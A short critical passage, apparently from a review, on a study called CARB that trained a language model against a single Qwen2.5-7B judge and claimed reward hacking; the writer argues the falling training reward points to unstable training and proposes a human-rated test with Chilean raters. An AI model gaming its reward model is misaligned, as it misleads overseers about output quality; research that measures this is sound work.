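CARB reports one attempt to observe reward hacking on cultural data. It trained a language model for 250 steps against a single Qwen2.5-7B judge that served all cultures. The training reward peaked at about step 100 and then fell, as did the reward on separate validation questions. CARB calls this reward hacking, but in reward hacking the training reward should keep rising while quality falls, so the run looks more like unstable training. A better test would train a language model against Chile's head at several strengths and have Chileans who supplied none of the labels compare the answers at each one.
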